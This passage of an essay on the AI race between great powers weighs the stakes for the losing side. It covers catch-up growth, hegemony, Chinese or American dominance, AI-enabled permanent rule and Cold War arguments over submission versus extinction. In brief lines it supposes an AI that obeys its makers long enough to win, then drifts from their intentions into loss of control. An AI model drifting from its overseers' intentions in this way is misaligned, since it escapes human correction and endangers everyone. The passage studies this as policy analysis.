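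Full automation could make the income gap between countries harder to close. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that poor countries have been able to catch up because foreign machines and know-how could quickly make their many workers more productive. Once machines can do all the work, that advantage disappears, and income per person in each country stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. This would be worse for Mali than for China or the United States, which would start with a lot of capital even if they lost the race.

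Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models how much income poorer countries would lose if AI automated their economies later. In the model, AI automates the leading economies over 15 years, after which they grow by 18% a year, and poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, mainly because an economy growing at 18% a year multiplies about fivefold in a decade. By the same rough arithmetic, a great power three years behind would give up about 40% of its potential income. Yet every country in the model eventually becomes far richer, including those that start late.

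World output growing at 18% a year would take about 28 years to increase a hundredfold. The present leaders might have left office long before the promised riches arrived, but they would feel the humiliation of losing at once.

The losing side's income also depends on who owns the AI. *What will AI do to global inequality* (2026) describes a rich North and a poor South in which AI replaces educated workers but not manual ones. Wages in the two regions converge, because educated workers, most of whom live in the North, lose their wage premium. Total incomes still diverge, because the North owns 80% of the AI and collects most of the profits. The South would need to own about two-thirds of the AI to keep the gap from widening. Even so, the South does not become poorer in absolute terms, and probably becomes richer.

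Most economists who have studied the question give the abundance argument some support, since a country can fall behind others without becoming poorer than it is now. But they assume that countries trade peacefully and respect each other's property. The winner of a race for superintelligence might refuse to sell chips to the losing country or forbid it to train advanced AI, even if that country were rich in capital and skilled people.

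### Whether the winner would trade or share

A winner with fully automated industry would not need the loser's workers. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that if human labour loses its value, poor countries lose their main route to wealth, which is selling the products of cheap labour to rich countries. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that people whom richer countries once exploited might instead be bypassed. The same could happen to factory workers in Shenzhen or programmers in Seattle if the other side won.

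The loser would still have some things to sell. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and expect that share to stay low for a long time. People may also keep paying for work done by other people. In a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which buyers valued a unique art print much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. Trammell expected such goods to remain a tiny part of spending, because machines would keep producing new things to buy.

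But a tiny part of an enormous economy can be a lot of money. In the example above, a winner with 60% of world output would produce 6,000 units. If it spent a third of 1% of this on the loser's minerals, beaches and handmade goods, the loser would earn 20 units, as much as its economy produces today.

The loser could also buy from the winner, though perhaps not cheaply. *What will AI do to global inequality* acknowledges that competition between suppliers of unlimited AI labour would push its price down towards the cost of electricity, and customers would get most of the benefit. But *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) points out that a seller with market power can keep prices high even when production costs almost nothing. A government that controlled the only superintelligence would have no competitors, so it might charge nearly as much for a cancer cure as the cure was worth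 to the loser. Even at that price, buying the cure would not make the loser worse off.

If the winner ignored the loser, the loser could carry on with its own factories and its own, less advanced AI. To make the loser poorer than it is today, the winner would have to harm it, for example by seizing territory, banning its AI industry or polluting the planet. A winner that was indifferent at first might still seize territory later if it wanted the land for solar panels and robot factories.

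The winner could raise the loser's income from 100 to 160 by giving away 60 units, or 1% of its output. But rich countries have often declined to make gifts this small. The United Nations has long asked them to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most have never done so. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that transfers large enough to offset the luck of being born in a rich or poor country are not happening. The Argument finds little precedent for large, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

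The best counterexample is American aid to Western Europe and Japan after 1945, which helped to rebuild two defeated enemies. But Washington wanted customers for its exports and allies against the Soviet Union, and the owner of a superintelligence might need neither. It might still want to be admired, or its leaders might simply be generous. A loser with nuclear weapons could also bargain. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some political power after automation, because the ability to destroy things gives people leverage even when nobody needs their labour. This is likely to be truer of a nuclear state than of a crowd of unemployed workers. (A later section discusses whether a winner could bind itself to share before the race is over.)

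### What growth cannot multiply

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects scarcity to persist even if machines can make almost everything. There is only one *Mona Lisa*, and land will probably become more expensive as other things become plentiful. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* that AI cannot end scarcity, and considers what this implies for the risks of AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict, then cite Tyssedal's article as the opposing view to Drexler's.

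Many of the things that states compete for stay scarce however rich the states become. Only one country can be the most powerful, and Beijing and Taipei cannot both have the final say over Taiwan. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks debates about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker who argued that abundance would relax the conflicts between different value systems. Abundance might ease a conflict over a budget, but it would do much less where each side wants to govern the same people by its own principles.

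Security is harder to classify. Both sides could be safe if both had perfect defences, but a country's safety often depends on its strength relative to its neighbours. In the running example, if the winner spent 3% of its output on its armed forces, that would be 180 units, nearly twice the loser's whole economy. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow everyone else combined and threaten them economically or militarily.

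Drexler concedes that people who want power over others and the security concerns of unequal actors are both problems for his proposal. He maintains that a poorer state could still defend itself, but defers the details. James Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons will remain powerful supports this claim. If Fearon is wrong, the loser would keep its new wealth only as long as the winner allowed it to.

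A government can therefore accept every premise about output and still reject the conclusion. Suppose that two rivals each have 20% of world output today, that the winner will have 60% and the loser 1%, and that output will grow a hundredfold. A citizen who cares only about their country's income, measured on the logarithmic scale from the table, scores the present at 0, defeat at 1.6 and victory at 5.7. The government also cares about position, so it adds the logarithm of its own income divided by its rival's. It still scores the present at 0, but defeat at −2.5 and victory at 9.8. It would rather keep things as they are than lose, although it knows that losing would make the country five times richer.

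If disaster would ruin the two countries equally, and the citizen and the government both score it at −4.6, the citizen's loss ratio is 1.5 and the government's is less than 0.2. Even thousandfold growth would raise the government's ratio only to about 0.4. Promises of abundance will do little to restrain such a government unless they come with some assurance about its position or safety.

Real citizens care about more than money. Some would give up a great deal of it for their country's independence, and others would worry about how the winner would treat them. But someone whose child has cancer might reasonably care more about a cure than about which country discovered it. Officials who have devoted their careers to national power may find such a person hard to imagine.

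National averages also don't show how income is distributed. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans own no stocks and that about a quarter have no wealth at all. If nearly all income went to the owners of capital, these people might gain nothing, whether American output rose fivefold after a defeat or 300-fold after a victory. Much would depend on whether their government could tax capital heavily and share out the proceeds. A defeated government would probably find this harder, because most of the capital would be in the winner's country.

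## Whether a victorious rival could rule well, and for how long

If the winner of the race could take back whatever it let the loser keep, the loser's prospects would depend on the winner's character. In the hopeful case, benevolent hegemony, one state dominates the rest and uses its power partly for their good. A government that expected to lose to such a state would have a high loss ratio and little reason to take risks to win.

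The loser would want to be treated well at the start, to be able to rely on that treatment continuing, and to have some way out if it stopped. A generous emperor may treat his subjects well, but they can't rely on that lasting if his heir is cruel. A constitution that nobody can amend is reliable, but people have no way out if it turns out to be a bad one.

### Kindness and domination

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the classic argument that everyone can gain from a dominant power. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he blamed the length and depth of the Great Depression on the lack of one. He argued that some country had to keep its markets open to other countries' unsold goods, go on lending abroad during the slump and supply cash in a financial panic. Britain had once done this but could no longer afford to, and the United States was able but unwilling. Other scholars developed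 his argument into hegemonic stability theory, the view that the world economy works best when one state is strong enough to look after it.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory. Both assume that the hegemon provides public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they pay. In the benevolent version, the hegemon pays for these goods and small countries get a free ride. In the coercive version, it makes the others contribute and may keep most of the benefit.

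Some of what a superintelligence could provide fits this description. If the winner stopped terrorists from releasing an engineered plague, the loser would be safer even if the winner despised it. But the winner could also coerce other countries by withholding medicines, advanced AI and military protection. Snidal also argued that the theory holds only under special conditions, because several states can often provide public goods together without a hegemon.

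The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) suggests an objection even to a hegemon that was always generous. It defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices whenever they like. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all day, but only because the master lets him, so he has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour. By the same reasoning, a defeated state that never received an order would still be unfree if the winner could give one at any time. A government can interfere with its citizens without dominating them, for example by taxing them, if they control it through elections and courts.

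Some of Pettit's critics reply that what matters is how likely the interference is. Many countries already live beside a neighbour that could easily defeat them, and most manage well enough. Canada could not have repelled an American invasion at any time in the past century, and for most of it few Canadians worried. Many began to worry when Donald Trump started calling for Canada to become the 51st American state. The balance of power hadn't changed, but Canadians' sense of security had depended on attitudes in Washington, which is the sort of dependence Pettit objects to.

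A government that values non-domination could reasonably score even a comfortable defeat well below victory. That doesn't make defeat as bad as disaster, because anyone who survived under an uncontrolled AI would also be dominated.

### China as the winner

Oscar Delaney considered the prospect of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rule in a forum post, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025). He isn't American, and he wondered whether his preference for an American victory came only from his friendships and travels.

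Delaney sees some reason to expect less repression once the Party's rule is secure, since governments police speech for fear of losing power. If everyone knew that a superintelligence had made rebellion impossible, the Party could safely ignore critics and minor protests. Tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent, so the Party would have less need to prevent violence by controlling what people think. Delaney tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than Chinese citizens have today, and fairly high average welfare.

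He also gives the main counter-evidence, that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched. Stalin launched the Great Purge in the 1930s after he had beaten his main rivals. China's record is mixed. Its citizens have far more freedom than they did under Mao, who had much cruder means of watching them. But the Party's surveillance was better than ever in the late 2010s, when it locked up perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. No ruler in history has been as safe as the one Delaney imagines, and Stalin may have purged the Soviet elite because he still feared it. But a dictator might still fear rebellion even if an AI had made it impossible.

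Delaney argues that the persecution of minorities would matter little to the overall value of the future, because the Party might assimilate them, however brutally, and nearly everyone who lived later would be culturally Chinese. This very long-term view would not comfort a defeated country such as the United States, since Americans would be one of those minorities if China ruled the world.

China might not want to rule the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which Mateusz wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis, found that the Party wants to lead in AI but has not stated any aim of dominating the world with it. It cites the political scientist David Kang, who thinks China has historically sought to be first in its region without conquering it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay from early 2026 on the dangers of fanatical movements, similarly suggests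 that Beijing's territorial ambitions may be limited to places it has long claimed. If so, defeat would be severe for Taiwan but mild for places China does not claim, such as Ohio. However, these ambitions formed when further conquest would have been ruinous, and they might grow if conquest became easy.

Delaney's larger worry is that a future controlled by a few Chinese Party leaders would miss most of its potential value, though he expects people would live fairly well. He thinks the best possible futures depend on moral discoveries that nobody has made yet. By his account, most of the recent widening of moral concern, to women, ethnic minorities and animals, started in the West because open societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. He blames China's political system rather than its culture for its being less open to such ideas, since democratic Taiwan does much better.

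On this view, even if Chinese rule would waste most of the future's potential, racing is justified only if American rule would waste much less. Suppose that a disaster would make the future worthless, that a Chinese-led future would achieve 10% of what is possible, and that an American-led one would achieve 90%. The loss ratio is then 10/80, or about 0.13, which would justify a very reckless race. But if the American-led future would achieve only 15%, the ratio is 10/5, or 2, which is too high to justify racing in the earlier example, where the threshold was 1.75.

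A commenter on the post objected that Delaney treats the Party's values as fixed, even though the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the past century. That is true, and the change after Mao's death was a great improvement. Whether a similar change could happen again depends on whether a Party with superintelligence would still lose its leaders to old age.

### The United States as the winner

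In the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a citizen of neither China nor the United States asked what life would be like for a foreigner under each government's AI. People who want America to win rarely address this question. Mateusz uses the term "beneficial US hegemony thesis" for the claim that it would be good if the United States were the first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and notes that its supporters usually don't say whom it would be good for. When pressed, they tend to say democratic values or humanity in general.

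The replies to the LessWrong post mostly defended America by pointing to its institutions. Voters, courts, newspapers and charities have some influence over the US government, while the Chinese Communist Party faces far fewer checks. One reply added that elections would give the United States several chances to change direction before anything became permanent, whereas China might get none.

There is good evidence that institutions like these prevent mass killing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. But foreigners can't vote in American elections, and American courts and newspapers do much less for them than for Americans. An Indonesian sociologist made this kind of objection in the comments on the paper. Anti-communist massacres in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and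 a million people in 1965 and 1966, and Western powers that claimed to stand for freedom encouraged the massacres and supplied intelligence. A count of deaths by regime type can miss the Western powers' responsibility, because Indonesians did the killing.

One of the essay's writers agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility for the massacres in Indonesia, but argued that democracies violate their own principles when they commit such crimes. The CIA had to hide its Cold War operations from Congress and the public, and the government later released documents that let people condemn what it had done. Another commenter replied that Marxists make the same excuse for communism. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lenin meant his system to have secret police and one-party rule, whereas the system James Madison helped design didn't call for massacres. Still, Americans could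 read about the killings only decades later, which was probably little comfort to the victims' families. A democracy's ability to correct itself protects foreigners only if the correction comes in time and voters care what happens to them.

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues more broadly against assuming that American rule would be benign. Its writer, a citizen of an American ally, thinks the US already uses AI in illegal wars and to hack foreign governments and companies. He adds in the comments that AI could automate American sanctions, so that people anywhere might lose access to their money for opposing US policy. The US has already imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a UN investigator who criticised Israel. Automating sanctions in this way would be domination in Pettit's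 sense, even without military force.

The same writer still slightly prefers an American victory for himself, but can see why much of the world would not. He cites a Gallup poll in which more people worldwide disapproved than approved of each power's leadership. Given how America has treated governments it dislikes, an official in Beijing would have little reason to think defeat was safe. For a Brazilian or a Kenyan, the difference between an American and a Chinese victory may be small compared with the difference between either one and extinction.

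### The survey on eternal punishment

A commenter on Delaney's post also pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment is much more common in the West than in China, and saw this as a reason to fear a Western-led future. The belief matters because a superintelligence might be able to build a real hell if someone wanted one.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey on this question. The researchers recruited 3,082 adults online in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and were reasonably consistent about what share of humanity deserved great happiness and what share deserved endless pain. (If the two shares added up to more than 110%, they dropped the respondent.)

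The figures below include only people who agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the punishment should last, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

| Statement | US, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, people should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| There should be a system that causes deserving people unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
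| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The results are weak evidence against the commenter's argument. China is mostly secular and still falls in the more punitive group, but the comparison between countries is unreliable. The researchers recruited their British and many of their American respondents through one website and the Chinese, Turkish, Pakistani and Saudi ones through another. Even within the United States, 39% of respondents from the first site were atheists or agnostics, against about 14% from the second. In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents passed the filters. Of those who did, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only about a fifth of that 51% gave consistent answers to the other two questions.

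Paid online survey respondents may also treat "unbearable pain forever" as a way to express how much they dislike criminals. The researchers acknowledge this and hope that few respondents would act on their answers. But they point out a powerful AI could make acting on a wish about as easy as ticking a box.

The leaders of either government would not be a random sample of the people surveyed. Support for creating hell was somewhat more common among people who scored high on sadism (a correlation of 0.25), and someone who wins absolute power could be worse than average or just more calculating. The survey gives reason to worry about unchecked power under either government, but little reason to prefer one over the other.

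### How past winners behaved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union in those years, although some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to use the monopoly to threaten the Soviets into accepting international control. Mateusz adds that the United States also held back in the 1950s, when it was still far ahead, and again in the early 2000s, when North Korea was close to getting the bomb.

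This restraint is only partly reassuring. The Americans had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Red Army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. Stalin still backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while America was the only nuclear power. America had a big advantage but not a decisive one, so we can't infer much from its restraint about how it would behave if it could win without losses.

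The occupations of Japan and West Germany show how the United States treated countries that were actually in its power. American officials drafted a democratic constitution for Japan in 1946, broke up the big landed estates and handed back power in 1952. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955. Few conquerors have behaved so well, but the Japanese had no say in whether the occupation would be generous, and the United States kept Okinawa until 1972. The generosity, like American aid in the same years, also helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union.

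East Germany shared West Germany's language and history and had suffered much the same war damage, but it had a different occupier. The Soviet Union stripped it of factories, installed a dictatorship and sent tanks against protesters in 1953. The winner's political system made a large difference to the Germans who lived under it.

Colonial history suggests that the winner's politics at home may not predict how it would rule other peoples. Belgium had an elected parliament when its king, Leopold II, took the Congo as his personal possession in 1885. He presented the project as humanitarian, then used forced labour to collect rubber and ivory, and millions of Congolese died. The Belgian state took over the colony in 1908, after foreign campaigners exposed the abuses. If one power controlled the whole world, there would be no one outside its rule to expose its abuses.

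One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that the common cause of such cases is an imbalance of power. He said the Mongols and the European colonists did what they did because nobody could stop them, and would have done so without any ideology. Someone replied that the United States was more dominant between about 1990 and 2015 than any other country in modern times, yet wars between states were unusually rare, so the values of the powerful must matter more. He answered that values can change, and that people who cannot influence a powerful ruler have no way to keep it kind.

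Both sides have a point, but neither gives enough weight to what the winner wants from the loser. Leopold wanted labour, which a winner with robots would not need. The settlement of North America and Australia is the more worrying precedent, because the settlers mostly wanted land, and they killed or drove out a great many of the people who already lived there.

### How AI could make a victor's rule permanent

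Every past empire ended, so people who suffered under one could hope that their grandchildren would not. In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan examined how the worst regimes ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to terror. Popular revolt played little part. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian government could last much longer if it solved the problem of succession and there were no free countries to compete with it or inspire its subjects. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

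AI could remove each of the usual exits:

- **Succession.** A ruler who never aged would need no heir. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions life extension and whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer. A ruler could also leave written instructions to an AI that would follow them after his death.
- **Defection.** Dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may change sides, as the Romanian army did in December 1989. The robot police that Aschenbrenner imagines never would.
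- **Revolt.** The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns have brought down many governments. But protest at home did not topple the most totalitarian ones, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Constant surveillance could expose a conspiracy before its members had even met.
- **Outside pressure.** Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge, and the Allies destroyed the Nazis. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such enemies. It could also afford stupid mistakes, like the Nazis' rejection of "Jewish physics", because no rival would overtake it.

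Lock-in means that institutions or values become practically impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that AI could cause it, in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022). Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and reinterpret the founders' wishes. Computers can copy information almost perfectly and correct errors, so an institution run by AI could keep many copies of its founding values in different places and restore any that changed. It could also consult emulations of the founders' brains about cases they had not foreseen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if it also had enough power to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years.

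The argument that a victor could lock in its rule assumes that people can align AI very well. An AI might obey its makers long enough to win the race but slowly drift from their intentions over the next few centuries, and the victor's empire would then end in a loss of control. Lock-in therefore requires better alignment than victory does, although a winner would have superintelligent help in achieving it.

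It also assumes that someone gains enough power to impose a lasting order on everyone else. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would leave power divided among several actors, up from about 50% in 2024. If power were divided, the loser would avoid foreign rule, but tyrants might remain in power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that each regime could permanently crush its own opponents while defensive weapons kept outsiders from intervening.

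Hitler promised a Reich that would last a thousand years, but Allied armies ended it after 12. His failure is a good reason to distrust rulers who promise permanence, but it is weaker evidence against lock-in, because a victorious superpower would no longer face rival armies that could defeat it. The ruler's own senior officials might be a more serious obstacle, since they would have strong reason to stop him before AI could replace them.

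How much permanence matters depends on how far ahead a government looks. Suppose that the victor starts out kind but has a 10% chance of turning cruel in each generation. On a scale from 0 for disaster to 100 for victory, the loser scores kind rule at 90 and cruel rule at 10. In the second row below, its people have a 50% chance per generation of bringing a cruel ruler's cruelty to an end. (All these figures are invented.)

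| | Share of first 10 generations under kind rule | Loss ratio | Share of first 100 generations under kind rule | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victor's kindness is locked in | 100% | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| The victor can turn cruel, but people can end it | 86% | 3.7 | 84% | 3.3 |
| The victor can turn cruel, and nobody can end it | 65% | 1.6 | 10% | 0.2 |

If no one could escape the victor's rule, even a well-meaning victor would be unsafe to rely on over the long run, because it could turn cruel at any point. A government that cared about the next hundred generations would then consider losing the race nearly as bad as losing control of superintelligence. Most governments don't look nearly that far ahead, so the victor's initial intentions would matter more to them.

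Locked-in kindness comes out best in the table, but it is hard to see how the loser could be sure of getting it. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. A state that let its rival win the race would give up far more. In principle, the winner could build an AI that enforced fixed rules on both sides. That might satisfy even Pettit if the loser helped to write the rules and could have them amended. But once the race was over, the winner would have little reason to build such an AI.

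## "Better dead than red" and whether submission can be worse than extinction

Living under cruel rule that nobody could ever escape might be nearly as bad as losing control of superintelligence, and some people would call it worse. A government that agreed with them would have a negative loss ratio and would race at any odds. During the Cold War, people who held this view said "better dead than red", and those who disagreed said "better red than dead". They were comparing nuclear war with Soviet victory, but philosophers argued about the ranking for three decades, and most of their arguments also apply to an AI race.

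### The slogan and its reverse

The earliest known use of the slogan in English was a joke in *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine, in 1930. The magazine mocked a Tennessee businessman who made his factory workers pray every morning to keep out dangerous ideas, and proposed "Better Dead than Red" as an epitaph for any who starved. The Nazis used a German version, *lieber tot als rot*, in earnest, and American anti-communists used the English one in earnest in the 1950s. The reversed slogan, "better red than dead", was in circulation by August 1958, when the *Oakland Tribune* wrote that it had already lost its appeal. People often credit it to the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, but he credited West German peace campaigners.

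The French novelist Jean Giono had made the same point in 1937, when he said he would rather be a living German than a dead Frenchman. Germany conquered France three years later, and most of the French survived and were free again by 1945. But Giono had assumed that the conqueror would let everyone submit, and the occupiers and their French helpers deported about 75,000 Jews, nearly all of whom died.

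### Russell, Hook and Jaspers

The best-known argument about whether submission is worse than extinction took place in 1958 in *The New Leader*, an anti-communist American weekly. Russell had said that if Moscow would not agree to controlled nuclear disarmament, he would favour disarming unilaterally, even if it led to communist domination. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, attacked this position in April in "A Foreign Policy for Survival". He thought a Soviet government that expected the West to give in would have no reason to agree to controls. Russell replied in May, Hook answered him in the same issue, and both wrote again in July.

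Russell held that communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction if those were the only alternatives left. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalled his main reason: nobody knows the future, and it may turn out far better than the past as long as humanity survives. He gave the example of the Mongol empire, where Genghis Khan's rule was horrible but Kublai Khan's, only about a generation later, was admirable. He conceded that Hook could have found examples on the other side.

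Russell and Hook each said what they would choose in the last resort, and their opponents read those choices as policies for the present. Russell remembered Hook as a man who would rather see humanity end than see Russia rule it, but Hook (1962) was more guarded in *Partisan Review*. He described the stakes of the Cold War as the freedom to say no to tyranny and to live differently from one's neighbours. But he also thought it absurd to treat nuclear war and surrender as the only alternatives, since the West was then suffering neither, and the balance of terror might, in his view, last until both sides disarmed under inspection. Russell's admirers thought his critics had misread him too. *The Quick and the Dead*, a 1958 article in the magazine *Worldview*, counted him among the Europeans who argued for "life" at all costs, by surrender if necessary, whereas The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished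 Dissenter* insisted that his 1959 book on nuclear war never advocates surrender.

Hook's best argument was that a worldwide communist victory could be permanent. The resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still fighting him, and after such a victory there would be none. Hook expected the new rulers to organise a fake underground to catch their opponents. With a monopoly of nuclear weapons, they could also order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or die with them. The Soviet Union's collapse less than 30 years after he wrote this seems to support Russell, but it never had a nuclear monopoly or control of the whole world. We therefore can't tell from its collapse whether Hook was wrong about a regime that had both, as the winner of a race for superintelligence might.

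The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had faced a version of the choice. His wife, Gertrud, was Jewish, and under the Nazis the couple were ready to kill themselves if the police came to deport her. American troops reached Heidelberg in the spring of 1945, about two weeks before the planned deportation. In *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man* (1958), Jaspers wrote that the bomb could destroy life and that total rule could destroy everything that makes life worth living. He thought it might be right to risk annihilation for freedom, but he didn't think calculation could settle the matter in advance.

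The Jasperses' plan is hard to fault. But they were deciding only about their own two lives, and they were saved because people in a country the Nazis had not conquered were still alive to rescue them.

### What the polls asked

During one of the crises over Berlin, Gallup's British poll asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time magazine, which called the question loaded, reported that 31% chose Red, 21% preferred nuclear war to communist subjugation, and 48% refused to answer. Few of the 21% can have expected to survive, because only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Fewer people, one in eight, thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war, and 81% put their faith in a summit meeting.

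Americans seemed more willing to fight. In the summer of 1954 the Harvard sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed a survey of 6,500 of them. *Not Many Worry About War*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that they were slightly pessimistic about whether communists could be kept from taking the rest of Europe and Asia without a world war, and that they overwhelmingly favoured fighting the Russians. Yet only 1% mentioned communists or restrictions on civil liberties among their general worries, and almost none of those worried about communism had any idea what a communist was. The Soviet Union also had few means of bombing American cities in 1954, so a war with it would have been much less dangerous for Americans than for Britons.

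Neither survey is good evidence that people would choose extinction. The British question didn't specify who would be dead. Some people may have had only their own death in mind, some the death of Britain, and a few the death of everyone on Earth.

### One slogan, four claims

Someone who says "better dead than red" could mean any of these:

1. I would rather die than submit.
2. My country should perish rather than submit.
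3. Humanity should perish rather than live under this enemy.
4. We should tell the enemy that we would rather perish, so that it leaves us alone.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, distinguishes personal, national and worldwide versions of "better dead than red". He accepts that no real policy offers a straight choice between war and subjection. But which outcome is worse matters a great deal when a government has to accept a higher chance of one to lower the chance of the other.

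Someone who says they would rather be dead than red can be sincere, and nobody else can refute them. But McMahan denies that this counts in favour of war, however many people say it. After a Soviet victory, people who preferred death could still choose it, while a nuclear war would leave no choice to those who would rather have lived under Soviet rule. So anyone who cares about liberty should prefer the outcome that leaves more people able to get what they want. This is a grim kind of liberty, since suicide is no real option for a parent with small children. A ruler with complete surveillance might also prevent it, but the argument seems right for ordinary tyrannies.

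The small island of Melos is a famous test case for the national claim. In 416 BC Athens ordered it to submit or be destroyed. The Melian leaders refused because they valued their freedom and hoped that Sparta would help. Sparta did not come, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. According to the historian Thucydides, the leaders had not let the Athenian envoys address the people. Athens lost its empire 12 years later, so if the islanders had paid tribute, they might have lived to be free again.

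Hook had a good reply to this sort of hindsight. He argued that if survival justifies giving in to the next dictator, the many people who died fighting Hitler and Mussolini might well ask why anyone expected them to resist. But a soldier who dies for his country expects the country to outlive him. McMahan points out that each of us could be willing to risk death on the assumption that others will survive, but that doesn't mean we are all willing to risk everyone's death.

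A nation may still be right to fight against terrible odds if the enemy intends to kill its people anyway, as the Jews of the Warsaw ghetto had good reason to believe in 1943. Submission then wouldn't save anyone, so the slogan's choice between death and subjection no longer applies.

### Choosing for everyone

Extinction would also kill people who had no part in the quarrel. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, counted 1.6 billion people in the five countries that practised nuclear deterrence, a third of the world's population at the time. The other two-thirds could die in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. Lackey cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that it is fair to impose a risk on someone who imposes a similar risk on you, as drivers do to one another. Countries without nuclear weapons imposed no such risk on the nuclear powers. The United States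 and China today have a little over a fifth of the world's people, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone else too.

Many of these bystanders would also have less to lose if the dominant superpower changed. McMahan asked whether it was worse to be a dissident in communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah, an American ally, and thought a Soviet victory might change little for much of the world. Extinction would also kill Soviet children, who would lose nothing from a Soviet victory.

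McMahan rejects the argument that concern for future generations favours risking extinction to avoid tyranny. According to that argument, extinction would leave no later generations to be worse off, whereas people born under a tyranny would suffer from it. McMahan replies, using an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that who is born depends on which couples meet and exactly when they conceive. A Soviet victory would have changed both, and after a century or two everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, the tyranny would not have made them worse off. We therefore can't decide between the two outcomes out of concern for particular victims, and have to ask which world would be better. A populated world with a bad government looks better than an empty one, especially as few people expected Soviet rule to last for ever.

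McMahan also argues that there is a positive reason to let future people exist:

1. It is wrong to create someone whose life will be nothing but misery, because it harms that person.
2. If creating a miserable person harms that person, creating a happy one benefits that person.
3. There is some reason to benefit people.
4. So there is some reason to bring happy people into existence.

Many people accept the first step but resist the conclusion. They feel that we owe something to a child who would suffer but nothing to a happy child who is never conceived, because there is no one to complain. McMahan replies that requiring a complainant would also permit policies that seem wrong. Suppose a government policy would make life slightly better now but much worse from 2300 onwards. Since the policy would also change who is alive in 2300, nobody would be worse off than they would otherwise have been,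 so nobody could complain.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the loss of people not yet born makes extinction worse. Someone who gives those people no weight must still count more than eight billion deaths against extinction. The case against preferring extinction to subjection therefore doesn't depend on future people, though counting them greatly affects how much worse extinction is.

### A threat that nobody should carry out

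The slogan "better dead than red" can be useful as a deterrent even if extinction is not better than submission. Anthony Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) describes two opposite conclusions drawn by people who agreed that no war fought with nuclear weapons could be sane or moral. Some wanted to get rid of the weapons, and others wanted to keep them because they saw deterrence as the only safe way to prevent such a war.

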